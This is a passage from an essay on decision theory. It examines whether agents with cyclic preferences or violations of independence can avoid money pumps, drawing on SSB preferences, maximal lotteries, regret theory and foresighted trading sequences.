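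This also causes a technical problem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires the parent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give a single outcome for certain. If "the son gets the gift by winning a fair toss" is an outcome, she must rank getting it for certain, but a toss that the son is certain to win isn't fair. She can assign this a number, such as the 12 above, but no choice could reveal it.

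### Would this rescue a cycle too?

If we may redescribe outcomes to protect independence from counterexamples, we should be able to protect transitivity just as easily. Mr. S. prefers professorship A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we call the first item "A when the alternative was B" and the last "A when the alternative was C", they are different outcomes, and the three preferences no longer form a cycle. Levy pointed out that nobody could violate acyclicity if we allowed such redescriptions.

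A new description of the options doesn't help in the same way when an agent faces a single menu. Mr. S. still has to compare the three posts however we describe them, and if he cares only about rank and pay, for each post there is still another he prefers. The new description helps only someone like Maurice, whose preferences among his three options had no cycle once he could have any of them.

The parent takes the toss whether we list two outcomes or four, but the description we use affects whether we say that she violates independence and whether we count her penny as wasted.

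### When both branches happen

Samuelson's argument depends on only one branch of a lottery occurring. More than one can sometimes occur when an agent is uncertain about where or who it is, which philosophers call *indexical uncertainty*.

Suppose a machine copies a sleeping agent. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms, and neither knows which it is. Either the red vaccine or the blue vaccine works, with equal probability, and the agent wants at least one of the original and the copy to get the vaccine that works. Each room has three buttons. The first gives the red vaccine, the second gives the blue, and the third gives red to the original and blue to the copy.

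Since the two reason identically, they press the same button. If they press red or blue, there is a 50% chance that neither is protected. The third button guarantees that one of them is. But from inside a room, the third button looks like an even chance of red or blue. The agent prefers this apparent mixture to either red or blue alone, just as the parent prefers the toss.

The original gets the red vaccine and the copy gets the blue one in the same world, so the objection that the branches never interact doesn't apply here. The red vaccine is useful in one room because the blue one is in the other. "I get the red vaccine" can't have a utility of its own, since its value depends on what happens in the other room.

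Copying isn't essential. Suppose two people are in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and neither knows which room they are in. Each has three buttons, labelled "1", "2" and "my room number". Both get $100 if they press buttons that stand for different numbers. If they reason alike, they win nothing by pressing "1" or "2" and always win by pressing "my room number".

These cases don't show that independence fails for ordinary gambles. An agent that chooses one policy for both rooms can describe its options by what happens in the whole world: two red vaccines, two blue, or one of each. The agent is then uncertain only about which vaccine works, and those possibilities do exclude one another. The third button has the highest expected utility, and the agent satisfies independence. The calculation no longer uses the agent's probability of being the original. In the axiom, p can be the probability that the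 world is a certain way, but treating it as the probability of being in a certain place in the world can make a sensible choice look like a violation.

### A theory that prefers some mixtures

The parent's preference can also be part of a general theory, such as *geometric rationality*, which gives an agent several utility functions, each with a weight. The agent calculates a lottery's expected utility under each function, then takes the weighted geometric mean of the results. This is the same as ordinary expected utility when there is only one function, but an agent with two or more sometimes prefers a mixture to every option in it.

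We can represent the parent's preferences with one utility function for each child, weighted equally, that equals 2 if the child gets the gift and 1 otherwise. Giving the gift to either child scores 2 × 1 = 2. The toss gives each child an expected utility of 1.5, so it scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the son wins with probability p, the score is (1 + p)(2 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Throwing the gift away scores 1 × 1 = 1.

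Selden uses a formula of the same form for a person who consumes two goods, such as wine and milk, where fairness is not at issue. The formula satisfies independence for gambles on one good when the amount of the other is fixed, but not for gambles on both. In his example, two lotteries each score 9/8, but when he mixes each one 50-50 with the same small bundle, they score 0.625 and 0.6125.

He also notes that the formula respects stochastic dominance when we compare amounts of each good separately. This helps defend the parent who pays a penny to toss the coin. By her ranking of final results, she has bought something worse, but if we look at each child separately, her penny has raised the daughter's chance of getting the gift from zero to one half.

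Geometric rationality can also reverse a preference between two sure things. Consider a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta, and the husband more strongly prefers Boston. He may also get a job in California, with probability 0.8, and they will certainly move there if he does. Suppose California is worth 2 to her and 10 to him:

| Plan | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Product |
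|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

If California is out of the question, they choose Boston. If it is still possible, they plan to move to Atlanta if the job there falls through, because the chance of California already benefits the husband so much. If he doesn't get the job and someone then offers to switch them to Boston for a small fee, they refuse, as a resolute chooser would, because they still count the chance he had of California. The husband could fairly ask why a job he didn't get should make up for a lifetime in Atlanta.

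## Circular preferences when the agent may randomise

The parent would rather toss a coin than choose between her children. Mr. S., who prefers post A to B, B to C, and C to A, may need a random choice even more than she does, because he has no maximal option among the three posts. He could draw lots, but so far the draw has only been a way to pick a post when his preferences don't determine one. If the draw is itself an option, then with some cyclic preferences there is nothing he prefers to it.

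### A roll of the die

The theory behind this uses *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) preferences, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982. Fishburn's theory gives each pair of options a number, φ(X, Y), that measures how strongly the agent prefers X to Y, whereas expected utility theory gives a number to each option separately.

"Skew-symmetric" means that φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y), so if the agent prefers X to Y with strength 2, the strength of its preference for Y over X is −2. "Bilinear" means that φ extends to lotteries by averaging over both of them. To compare lotteries p and q, the agent pairs every outcome of p with every outcome of q, multiplies φ for each pair by the two probabilities, and adds up the results:

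φ(p, q) = Σ p(X) × q(Y) × φ(X, Y).

The agent prefers p to q if and only if the total is positive. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y), as *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) points out. In that case the three strengths around any circle add up to 0, so they can't all be positive.

Suppose that for Mr. S. φ(A, B) = 1, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 3. These numbers could come from counting criteria, as in Kenneth May's example. Suppose he judges the posts on twelve criteria. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on three of them; B, C, A on five; and C, A, B on four. A is better than B on seven criteria and worse on five, a margin of 2. The margin is 4 for B over C and 6 for C over A. Halving these margins gives the strengths above.

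Now he rolls a die. He takes A if it shows 1 or 2, B if it shows 3, 4 or 5, and C if it shows 6. This gives him A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Compared with each post, the roll scores as follows:

| Compared with | When it gives A | When it gives B | When it gives C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| B | +1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

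The roll's score against any other lottery over the posts is an average of these totals, so it is also 0. Mr. S. therefore prefers no other lottery to the roll, which makes it maximal. It is also the only maximal option, because every other lottery loses to at least one of the posts. An equal chance of all three, for example, loses to both B and C.

A lottery like this is called a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras proposed such lotteries in 1965, and they can also settle votes in which the majority's preferences run in a circle.

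Mr. S. is indifferent between the roll and every other option, whereas the parent prefers randomising to any of its possible outcomes. For every option except the roll, there is another that Mr. S. likes better.

Choosing the roll also doesn't violate Amartya Sen's property α. When the menu held only the three posts, any choice Mr. S. made violated α, because he would have refused the same post on some smaller menu. But he may take the roll from any smaller menu that includes it. A menu of A, C and their mixtures doesn't include the roll, so his not taking it there doesn't violate α. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that agents with SSB preferences satisfy this version of α if they choose maximal options and every menu contains all the mixtures of its members.

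### Why there is always a maximal lottery

Suppose two players each secretly name a post. If one names X and the other Y, the first wins φ(X, Y) pounds from the second. If the three strengths were equal, this would be rock–paper–scissors. A player who always names the same post loses to an opponent who knows it, but one who picks each of the three with probability 1/3 breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows the probabilities. Mr. S.'s die gives the probabilities that break even in the same way when the stakes are unequal.

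In 1928 von Neumann proved that every game of this kind has a solution, provided each player has finitely many moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. His minimax theorem states that

max over p of (min over q of φ(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of φ(p, q)).

The left side is the highest average gain that the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest average gain to which the second player can limit the first. Both players have the same moves in this game, and swapping their strategies turns every gain into an equal loss, so the right side is minus the left side. Since the two sides are equal, both are 0. So some lottery scores at least 0 against every other lottery, and the agent prefers no other lottery to it.

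This argument works for any finite number of options and any SSB preferences over them, however many cycles they contain. With three options in a cycle, the probability of each option is proportional to the strength of preference between the other two. Mr. S.'s die therefore has two faces for A, three for B and one for C.

If Mr. S. comes to prefer C to A twice as strongly, so that φ(C, A) is 6, the probability of C falls from 1/6 to 1/9, while the probability of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This makes sense in the game, because naming A has become riskier and naming B beats C. It is less clear why someone choosing a job should become less likely to get a post because he likes it more.

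Still, the strengths of Mr. S.'s preferences now affect what he does. The Uncovered-Choice Rule allowed him to take any of the three posts, but a maximal lottery sets the probability that he takes each one.

A maximal lottery can also exclude an option that beats one of the others. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 votes each but beats B by 10. If φ is the majority's margin, the maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C a probability of 2/3, and D a probability of 0. It ties with A, B and C and beats D by 65.

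The minimax theorem as stated covers only finite sets of outcomes. *Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) gives conditions under which a maximal lottery also exists for an infinite set. These conditions can't cover every infinite set. For example, randomising doesn't help the agent that may name any whole number of pounds if it maximises expected money, because adding a pound to every prize improves any lottery with a finite average.

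### Two conditions

Randomising gives the agent a maximal option only if the menu contains the right mixture. Suppose Mr. S. can randomise only by tossing a fair coin any fixed number of times. He can't produce a probability of exactly 1/3, because every probability he can produce is a whole number divided by a power of two. Every mixture he can make therefore loses to one of the posts, so he has no maximal option. But he can get as close to the maximal lottery as he likes, so the preference against his choice can be as weak as he likes.

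The agent's preferences over lotteries must also have the SSB form. Brandl and Brandt show that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy three conditions. *Continuity* requires that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. *Convexity* requires, among other things, that if the agent prefers both X and Y to Z, it also prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z. *Symmetry* makes it possible to treat the strength of a preference for X over Y as equal and opposite to the strength for Y over X. Fishburn was unsure whether this was a claim about people or just a convention.

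Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that, even without symmetry, continuous and convex preferences guarantee a maximal option if the menu contains all mixtures of its members and includes its edges. The coin-tossing menu doesn't meet this condition because it leaves out some mixtures.

SSB preferences satisfy two of the four axioms in Gustafsson's list, completeness and continuity, but can violate the other two, transitivity and independence. Fishburn didn't regard the loss of transitivity as serious. He wrote that he had long ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory" (quoted in Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, 2026). His *SSB utility theory* (1984) bases choice on maximal options instead.

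But an agent with a cycle can't give up transitivity alone. Mr. S. prefers A to B. If we mix each half and half with C, the strength of his preference for the first mixture over the second is

¼ × (φ(A, B) + φ(A, C) + φ(C, B)) = ¼ × (1 − 3 − 2) = −1.

So he prefers the mixture containing B, which violates independence.

Randomising can give an agent with circular preferences over the three posts a maximal option only if the agent violates independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and satisfies independence. Any lottery over the posts gives at least one of them a positive probability. If that post is B, the agent can move B's probability to A. Since it prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer the new lottery. In the same way, it can replace C with B, or A with C. So for every lottery there is another that the agent prefers, and it has no maximal option even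 when every lottery is available.

The commenter on Armstrong's post claimed that violating independence does no harm in a single decision. A stronger claim holds for an agent that has circular preferences and can randomise. Such an agent must violate independence to have a maximal option, meaning one to which it prefers no other available option.

### The same posts without a rescue

An agent can easily have the wrong kind of preferences for this. Suppose Mr. S. still uses his twelve criteria but compares lotteries differently. On each criterion he gives the best post 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst one 0. He prefers the lottery that has the higher average points on more criteria. Among the posts themselves, this gives the same preferences as before.

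Now take the original die roll and replace B with A, so that he takes A on any number from 1 to 5 and C on 6:

| Criteria | Average points, original roll | Average points, B replaced with A |
|---|---|---|
| Three that rank A, B, C | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| Five that rank B, C, A | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Four that rank C, A, B | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The new lottery does better on seven criteria and worse on five, so he prefers it to the roll that was maximal before. He has no maximal lottery, because this way of comparing lotteries satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one narrows the gap between their averages on every criterion, but never changes which one does better.

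These preferences fail convexity. He prefers each of three lotteries to the original roll: one moves a probability of 1/6 from B to A, another moves 1/6 from C to B, and the third moves 1/6 from A to C. An equal mixture of the three is the original roll, because the changes cancel out. Convexity would therefore require him to prefer the roll to itself.

If we replace the criteria with voters who each maximise expected utility, this rule is ordinary majority voting on lotteries. Such a vote may have no maximal option, as Brandl and Brandt note, citing Richard Zeckhauser's 1969 work.

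So when preferences among the posts form a cycle, whether randomising helps depends on how the agent compares gambles on them. Under the SSB rule, a large advantage on a few comparisons can outweigh a small disadvantage on many. The rule that counts criteria ignores the size of each advantage, so some majority of criteria always favours a change.

### After the die lands

Suppose Mr. S. has SSB preferences, rolls the die and gets a 4. He now has post B, but he prefers A, which he could have taken. Whatever number comes up, he will prefer some other post to the one he gets.

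After every roll, he will want to exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B if he can choose again. Making these exchanges would give him A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/3. But before the roll, he is indifferent between this lottery and the original one, and he has no reason to plan any exchanges.

This solution therefore works only if he can't choose again or can carry out a plan he no longer prefers. An agent that makes a single policy choice meets the first condition because it has no further decision to make, though it may still regret the result.

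Brandl and Brandt use maximal lotteries to answer the money pump. They say that the pump splits the menu into separate pairs, and that an agent with access to every mixture could take the one it likes best and wouldn't be tempted to exchange it. This is true only until the lottery resolves. Even before then, a maximal lottery is only weakly preferred to the alternatives. Mr. S. is indifferent between the roll and post A, so he has no reason to refuse a swap, and once he has A he will want C.

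Becker and colleagues show that this weakness matters when objects are divided among several people. They describe three people who each receive one of three objects by lottery. The third person's maximal lottery is an even chance of two of the objects, but he is indifferent between this and getting one of them for certain, even though he prefers another object to that one. Giving him that object for certain would make the other two better off. An assignment that gives everyone a maximal lottery among those they can afford can therefore be inefficient, because another assignment would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

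The problem of the lottery resolving doesn't arise when the agent can combine the options instead of drawing one at random. The delegates can combine the four budgets by taking a sixth of A, a sixth of B and two thirds of C, and spend about 25% on education, 26.7% on transport, 30% on health and 18.3% on the military. They are then not left with a randomly drawn budget that a majority would replace. Similarly, if Mr. S. could hold post A for four months of the year, B for six and C for two, he wouldn't need a lottery to assign him one of them.

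But the theory requires strengths of preference to average in the same way for shares as for probabilities. Brandl and Brandt admit that for budgets this rules out diminishing returns and any effect of one department's spending on the value of another's. Samuelson's point that tea and milk can't interact when a person gets only one of them supports averaging for lotteries but counts against it for shares. Someone who holds three posts each year has all three, and might find that they go badly together.

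### A better result on every face

A more serious objection applies even if Mr. S. never chooses again. One option *dominates* another *state-wise* if the agent finds its result at least as good in every possible state of the world, and prefers its result in at least one. The coffee drinker's weather gambles relied on this principle. Compare the maximal die roll with a plan that uses the same die:

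| Die | Maximal lottery | Rival plan | Strength of preference for the rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | C | 3 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | B | A | 1 |
| 6 | C | B | 2 |

Mr. S. prefers the rival plan's result whatever the die shows, so the rival plan dominates the maximal lottery. But he is indifferent between the two as lotteries, because the SSB formula uses only the probability of each post, not which faces of the die lead to it. In effect, the formula compares the plans as if each used its own die.

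With separate dice, neither plan would dominate the other, because one might yield A when the other yielded B, or the other way round. But an agent that makes a single policy choice can decide what to do after each face of one die, so its menu includes both plans in the table.

Whatever posts Mr. S. assigns to the faces, he can replace each post with the one he prefers to it, and the new plan will dominate the old one. So he has no maximal plan, however he randomises, unless he gives up state-wise dominance and allows himself to take a plan when another would give him something he prefers in every state.

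He might reply that dominance can't guide him anyway. If he replaces every post in his plan with the one he prefers to it, and does this three times, he returns to the plan he started with. Following dominance would take him around the same circle as before, so he has good reason to ignore it.

This reply explains why he can't follow dominance, but it doesn't make dominance look wrong. An agent with transitive preferences over final outcomes can always follow dominance on a finite menu, and Savage's remark about "any sane preferer" appeals to much the same idea. It seems more natural to blame the cyclic preferences than dominance. Mr. S. can choose a maximal lottery, but to do so he has to stop caring which result he gets in which state, even though he will see the die.

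### Where the cycles might come from

*Regret theory*, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 and David Bell developed in a similar form, offers one reason someone might have cyclic preferences. An agent that chooses one gamble over another may later compare what it got with what the other would have paid in the same state. If missing out on a large sum hurts disproportionately more than missing out on a small one, the agent has a reason to avoid choices that risk missing out on a large sum.

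Suppose a spinner is equally likely to land on each colour:

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3 | £2 | £1 |
| B | £1 | £3 | £2 |
| C | £2 | £1 | £3 |

Suppose the regret from missing out on an amount is the square of that amount, and the pleasure of doing better by the same amount is equally strong. Gamble A pays £2 more than B on red and £1 less on each of the other colours. Its total advantage is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the agent prefers A to B. The agent also prefers B to C and C to A by the same calculation, even though all three gambles are the same lottery.

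Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, give a general version of this approach. The agent calculates φ for the two results in each state, weights it by the state's probability, and adds up the weighted values. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives a rule of this kind from Savage's axioms by weakening the requirement that preferences form an ordering and adding an explicit dominance principle.

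If Mr. S. uses this state-by-state rule, he doesn't accept the maximal die roll, because he prefers the rival plan with strength 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/6, or about 1.83, instead of 0. Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory and SSB theory coincide for options that resolve independently, so he would not prefer any rival to the roll if every rival used a separate die. But someone motivated by regret has good reason to care what another plan would have given him on the same roll.

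An agent that feels regret may still have an acceptable choice when all three gambles are on the menu. Suppose it compares its winnings with the most it could have won. On every colour one of the gambles pays £3, and each gamble falls short of that by £0 on one colour, £1 on another and £2 on the third, so the agent is indifferent among all three. As with Broome's traveller Maurice, the reasons behind its preferences between pairs don't have to produce a cycle on the larger menu.

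Cycles can also come from preferring whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, even when the gambles resolve independently. Suppose A pays £3 for certain, B pays £5 with probability 0.45 and otherwise £2, and C pays £4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise £1. Then A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, an example of the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries inspired by this paradox and tested whether people's preferences over them cycled. They also considered whether random variation in transitive preferences could explain the results.

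This rule has the SSB form, with φ equal to 1 whenever the first sum is larger than the second. The maximal lottery over the three gambles gives A a probability of about 53%, B about 31% and C about 16%. State-wise dominance causes much less trouble here than it did for Mr. S., because the agent always prefers more money, so its preferences over final sums are transitive. It prefers a plan that pays more than another in every state, and these preferences never form a cycle. Its preferences cycle only among unresolved gambles, so it could still want to switch after the die picks a gamble and before that gamble pays out.

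## A money pump against an agent that plans the whole sequence at once

If Mr. S. can't randomise, he still has no maximal option among his three posts. But the usual objection to his preferences is that they will cost him money through a series of trades. An agent that settles all its trades in one decision might avoid these losses.

Suppose Mr. S. holds the contract for post A. The department head will let him swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A at a price of $20. Refusing any offer ends the trading. If he accepts all three, he ends up with A−, which is post A minus $20.

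If Mr. S. considers each trade alone, he accepts all three, because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B. He ends up with A−, although he could have kept A for free. He accepts the last trade only if he still prefers A to B after a $20 charge. Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that some charge is always small enough not to reverse the preference, because anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin.

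Now let Mr. S. decide about all three offers at the start. There are eight ways to answer yes or no three times, but only four results:

| Result | How he gets it | What he likes less | What he likes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses the first offer | B, A− | C |
| C | Accepts one offer | A, A− | B |
| B | Accepts two offers | C | A, A− |
| A− | Accepts all three | B | A, C |

The agent prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to A, so all four outcomes lie in one cycle and none of them is maximal.

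Whether he pays the $20 therefore depends on which rule he falls back on. The top cycle contains every result on the menu, so a rule that permits anything in it permits A−. Mr. S. prefers A to A− and also to B, the only result that A− beats, so A covers A−. A rule that permits only the uncovered set therefore excludes A−. No result covers A, B or C, so he may still take any of those.

He can still end up with A− when he makes only one decision, if he reaches it by comparing results in pairs. Suppose he goes through the list A, C, B, A−, always keeping the one he prefers. He moves to C, then B, then A−, as he did when he traded. Two of the 24 possible orders of the list lead him to A−.

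He can do better if he can randomise and has the skew-symmetric bilinear preferences from the previous section. Suppose paying the $20 weakens his preference for A over any alternative by the same small amount ε. The die roll that was maximal among the three posts then beats A− by ε, so it is still maximal, and it never gives him A−. Without randomising, a single plan can save him the $20 but can't give him a maximal option.

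To avoid paying, the agent must also be unable to reconsider its plan or willing to keep to it. A naive chooser that uses the uncovered set might plan to accept two offers and finish with B. When it reaches the third offer, only B and A− are left. A is no longer available to cover A−, so the agent pays.

### Pumps for agents that look ahead

Schick objected that Mr. S. would stop trading once he saw "which way the wind is blowing" (quoted in *Money Pump with Foresight*). Losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality, so the pump counts against Mr. S. only if he knows all the offers in advance.

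If he does, he can work backwards like a sophisticated chooser. At the third offer he would take A−. He would therefore refuse the second offer, because accepting it would lead to A− and he prefers to keep C. So he accepts the first offer, which leaves him with C instead of A. He ends up with a post he prefers to the one he started with, and he has lost no money.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works on this agent too. In a simplified version, the department head makes three offers in total and repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses. The result depends only on how many offers he accepts: none leaves him with A, one gives him C, two give him B, and three give him A−.

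Mr. S. will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because he always prefers it to what he has. He knows this when he considers the second offer, so he can see that accepting it will add one swap to the total. He always prefers the result of one more swap, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, and he ends up with A−. Rabinowicz proves that the method works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the charges never reverse a preference.

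However, this argument requires Mr. S. to predict what he would do after refusing an offer he should have accepted. If he had already made one mistake, he may have no reason to trust himself not to make another. Gustafsson shows that if Mr. S. expects certain mistakes of this kind, he should refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by putting the payment first. Mr. S. holds A, and the department head first offers to swap it for A−, which amounts to paying $20 for nothing. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, and if he refuses that, he can swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

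Mr. S. reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That means the first offer is a choice between A− and B, so he pays the $20 immediately.

This argument doesn't require the agent to trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The agent then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake. If refusing that offer is also rational, the agent will expect to take C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and it would take B. Since it prefers A− to B, refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

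Mr. S. may lose much more than $20. If a cent never reverses any of his preferences, the department head can prepare about a hundred million offers. The last is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on. Mr. S. accepts the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already described a similar series in which the agent misses out on a bonus. The agent stops at A because the next step would lead to B, although continuing to the end would have given it A with some extra money. Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* instead answers Schick with dominance reasoning, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't find this quite satisfactory.

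| Pump | Considers each trade alone | Works backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing ends the trading | A− | C |
| The department head repeats refused offers | A− | A− |
| The department head asks for the payment first | C | A− |

In the last pump, the agent that considers each trade alone does better. It refuses A− and B because it prefers A to both, and then takes C for free.

An agent that chooses one plan faces the same decision in all three pumps, because the possible results are always A, B, C and A−. Neither the order of the offers nor their repetition affects its choice. If it uses the uncovered-set rule, it doesn't pay in any of the pumps.

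### Borrowing the rule without the single plan

Arif Ahmed suggested a way for agents that choose step by step to get some of this protection. As *Money-Pump Arguments* describes it, a *self-regulating* agent avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to a result it wouldn't choose from the full menu. If Mr. S. were self-regulating, he would refuse to pay the $20 in the third pump. Gustafsson thinks the argument from trust still shows that this refusal is irrational, but he also offers a pump that works on self-regulating agents.

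Suppose a draw will give Mr. S. one of the three posts, each with probability 1/3. Before the draw, he can pay $20 to receive no further offers. If he doesn't, he can pay $40 after the draw to swap his post for the one he prefers to it.

He will want the swap whatever he draws, so refusing the first offer will give him an equal chance of each post, minus $40, while accepting it will give him the same chances minus $20. He wouldn't choose either of these gambles from the full menu, because he could have the same chances for free. But he can't avoid ending up with one or the other, so self-regulation forbids neither refusing the offer nor paying the $20.

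An agent that chooses a single plan can refuse every offer and keep the free draw, but whether it wants to depends on how it compares plans. If Mr. S. compares only the chances of each result, he prefers the free draw to paying either sum. If he compares the plans one outcome of the draw at a time, he prefers to swap every time, because he likes the new post better even after paying $40.

Always swapping is maximal on that second way of comparing plans, so he will plan from the start to spend $40 on chances he could have had for free. He wouldn't see this as a loss, since he always prefers the post he ends up with to the one he drew. Still, choosing a single plan doesn't protect him from every payment that looks wasteful to an outsider.

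### Judging each step by what follows it

The pumps for agents with foresight all assume that, at each step, the agent may consider only the options it can still reach. Gustafsson calls this premise *Decision-Tree Separability*, and it is much like Hammond's second premise. At the third offer in the first pump, for example, Mr. S. must choose between A− and B without considering that he could have kept A. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for independence also relies on Decision-Tree Separability.

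*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Gustafsson's book, rejects this premise and therefore the pumps, arguing that an agent may reasonably care about what could have happened but didn't. But the post also says that transitivity seems correct. These views are compatible because Mr. S. has no maximal option even if we never consider what he should do partway through a series of trades.

Rabinowicz argues that being exploited doesn't prove an agent irrational. He compares an agent with cyclic preferences to a couple who own everything jointly and can each trade without the other. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. She swaps A for C, he swaps C for B, and she then pays to swap B for A. The couple has A again but less money, even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences.

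Gustafsson answers a similar comparison by pointing out that the people in it want different things, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout and knows what he has already done, so he should have no trouble coordinating with himself. This difference is real, but if the couple or Mr. S. could settle every trade in one decision, they would have nothing to coordinate afterwards.

Rabinowicz also considers how a resolute agent with cyclic preferences would plan. He treats a preference between two options as a judgement about which is worth choosing when only those two are available. He calls a cycle *benign* if at least one of its options is worth choosing when they are all available, in which case the agent can plan to get such an option and avoid the pump. He calls it *vicious* if none of them is, in which case no plan is justified and the agent faces "a genuine quandary".

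McClennen avoids the quandary by assuming that every menu contains something worth choosing. This assumption needs a defence when applied to Mr. S. Even if his cycle is called benign, he has no maximal option, because for each of the three posts, he prefers one of the others. His preferences between pairs therefore can't be what makes any post worth choosing from the full menu.

### Strong and weak pumps

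Armstrong distinguished two kinds of money pump in his blog post *Money pumping* (2009). This distinction might seem to explain why violating transitivity would be worse than violating independence.

He defines a money pump as a series of trades that brings an agent back to where it started, in which the agent is willing to make every trade and prefers at least one of them to not trading. The other party can charge a small fee for the trade the agent prefers. If the agent prefers every trade to not trading, the pump is *strict*.

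A *strong* pump returns the agent to its starting situation, with the same possessions and the same unresolved lotteries, so the other party can run it again immediately. A *weak* pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, but some lotteries may have resolved in the meantime. It works only once for each set-up.

The first pump against Mr. S. is strong because he ends up with the post he started with and has lost only the fee. The pump against the Allais agent, in which a dealer sold the agent two exchanges, is weak. The draw was over by the second exchange, so the dealer couldn't start again with the same ticket.

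Armstrong assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and continuous, and that it reverses a preference only when the circumstances are objectively different. He claims that, under these assumptions, the agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive.

Suppose an agent with transitive preferences makes a series of trades that takes it from A back to A, and it finds each thing it receives at least as good as the thing it gives up. It can't strictly prefer the thing it receives in any of these trades, because the remaining trades lead back to the thing it gave up, which by transitivity must be at least as good as the thing it received.

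Suppose the agent's preferences aren't transitive, so that it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, but doesn't find A at least as good as C. Because its preferences are complete, it must prefer C to A. It will therefore pay a little to swap A for C, and is then willing to swap C for B and B for A.

Armstrong also says that an agent is immune to strict strong pumps exactly when its strict preferences are transitive. This condition is stronger than necessary. Strict preferences can fail to be transitive without forming a cycle, as when Mr. S. was indifferent between A and C. Without a cycle, no series of trades that he strictly prefers can bring him back to where he started.

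For weak pumps, Armstrong also assumes that preferences are transitive, and claims that the agent is immune if and only if it satisfies independence. His proof uses another version of independence, which is equivalent given the other axioms. Under this version, an agent that prefers pW + (1−p)Y to pX + (1−p)Z must also prefer W to X or Y to Z.

Suppose an agent violates this condition. It holds the lottery that gives X or Z and prefers the one that gives W or Y, even though it finds X at least as good as W and Z at least as good as Y. Before the draw, it pays a fee to swap lotteries. After the draw, it is willing to swap W for X, or Y for Z. Once it does, it has what it would have had without trading, minus the fee.

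If an agent satisfies the condition, any exchange it prefers before the draw will give it something better in at least one case. By transitivity, no series of trades it is willing to make can then take it back to what it would have had in that case. A pump might still work in the other case, but it can't guarantee a loss.

Armstrong later added that his results don't need continuity if we use this version of independence. Even without continuity, an agent that violates independence is open to a weak pump.

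For example, suppose the parent who prefers to toss a coin is about to give the gift to her son, and pays a penny to toss a coin instead. If her daughter wins, the parent doesn't mind which child has the gift, so she is willing to let her son have it after all. He gets the gift either way, and she has lost a penny. The pump isn't strict, because she is indifferent to the last exchange.

She can avoid the pump by honouring the toss, as the mother in Machina's story does. She might also say that the penny bought her a fair procedure. In the comments under his post, Armstrong accepts a similar point about someone who pays to remove a worrying uncertainty. We could describe this person as having paid for a service or as having been exploited.

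Someone can use a strong pump to drain an agent's money only if the agent decides again in each round. This danger is why strong pumps look worse than weak ones. Suppose the department head is ready to take Mr. S. around the circle 1,000 times at $20 a round. Mr. S. loses $20,000 if he trades step by step, but if he settles everything at the start, he can plan to refuse every offer and keep A. Under the uncovered-set rule, he can't choose a plan that ends with A minus any of the fees, provided that he prefers A without fees to everything he prefers A minus those fees to.

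Armstrong ends by noting that an agent that violates independence can foresee the pump and compensate for it. He says this only about independence, but Mr. S. can also avoid paying for his cycle by choosing a single plan. If making one decision is enough to avoid the weak pump, it is enough to avoid the strong one too. Susceptibility to money pumps therefore can't be what makes cycles worse than violations of independence for an agent that chooses only once.

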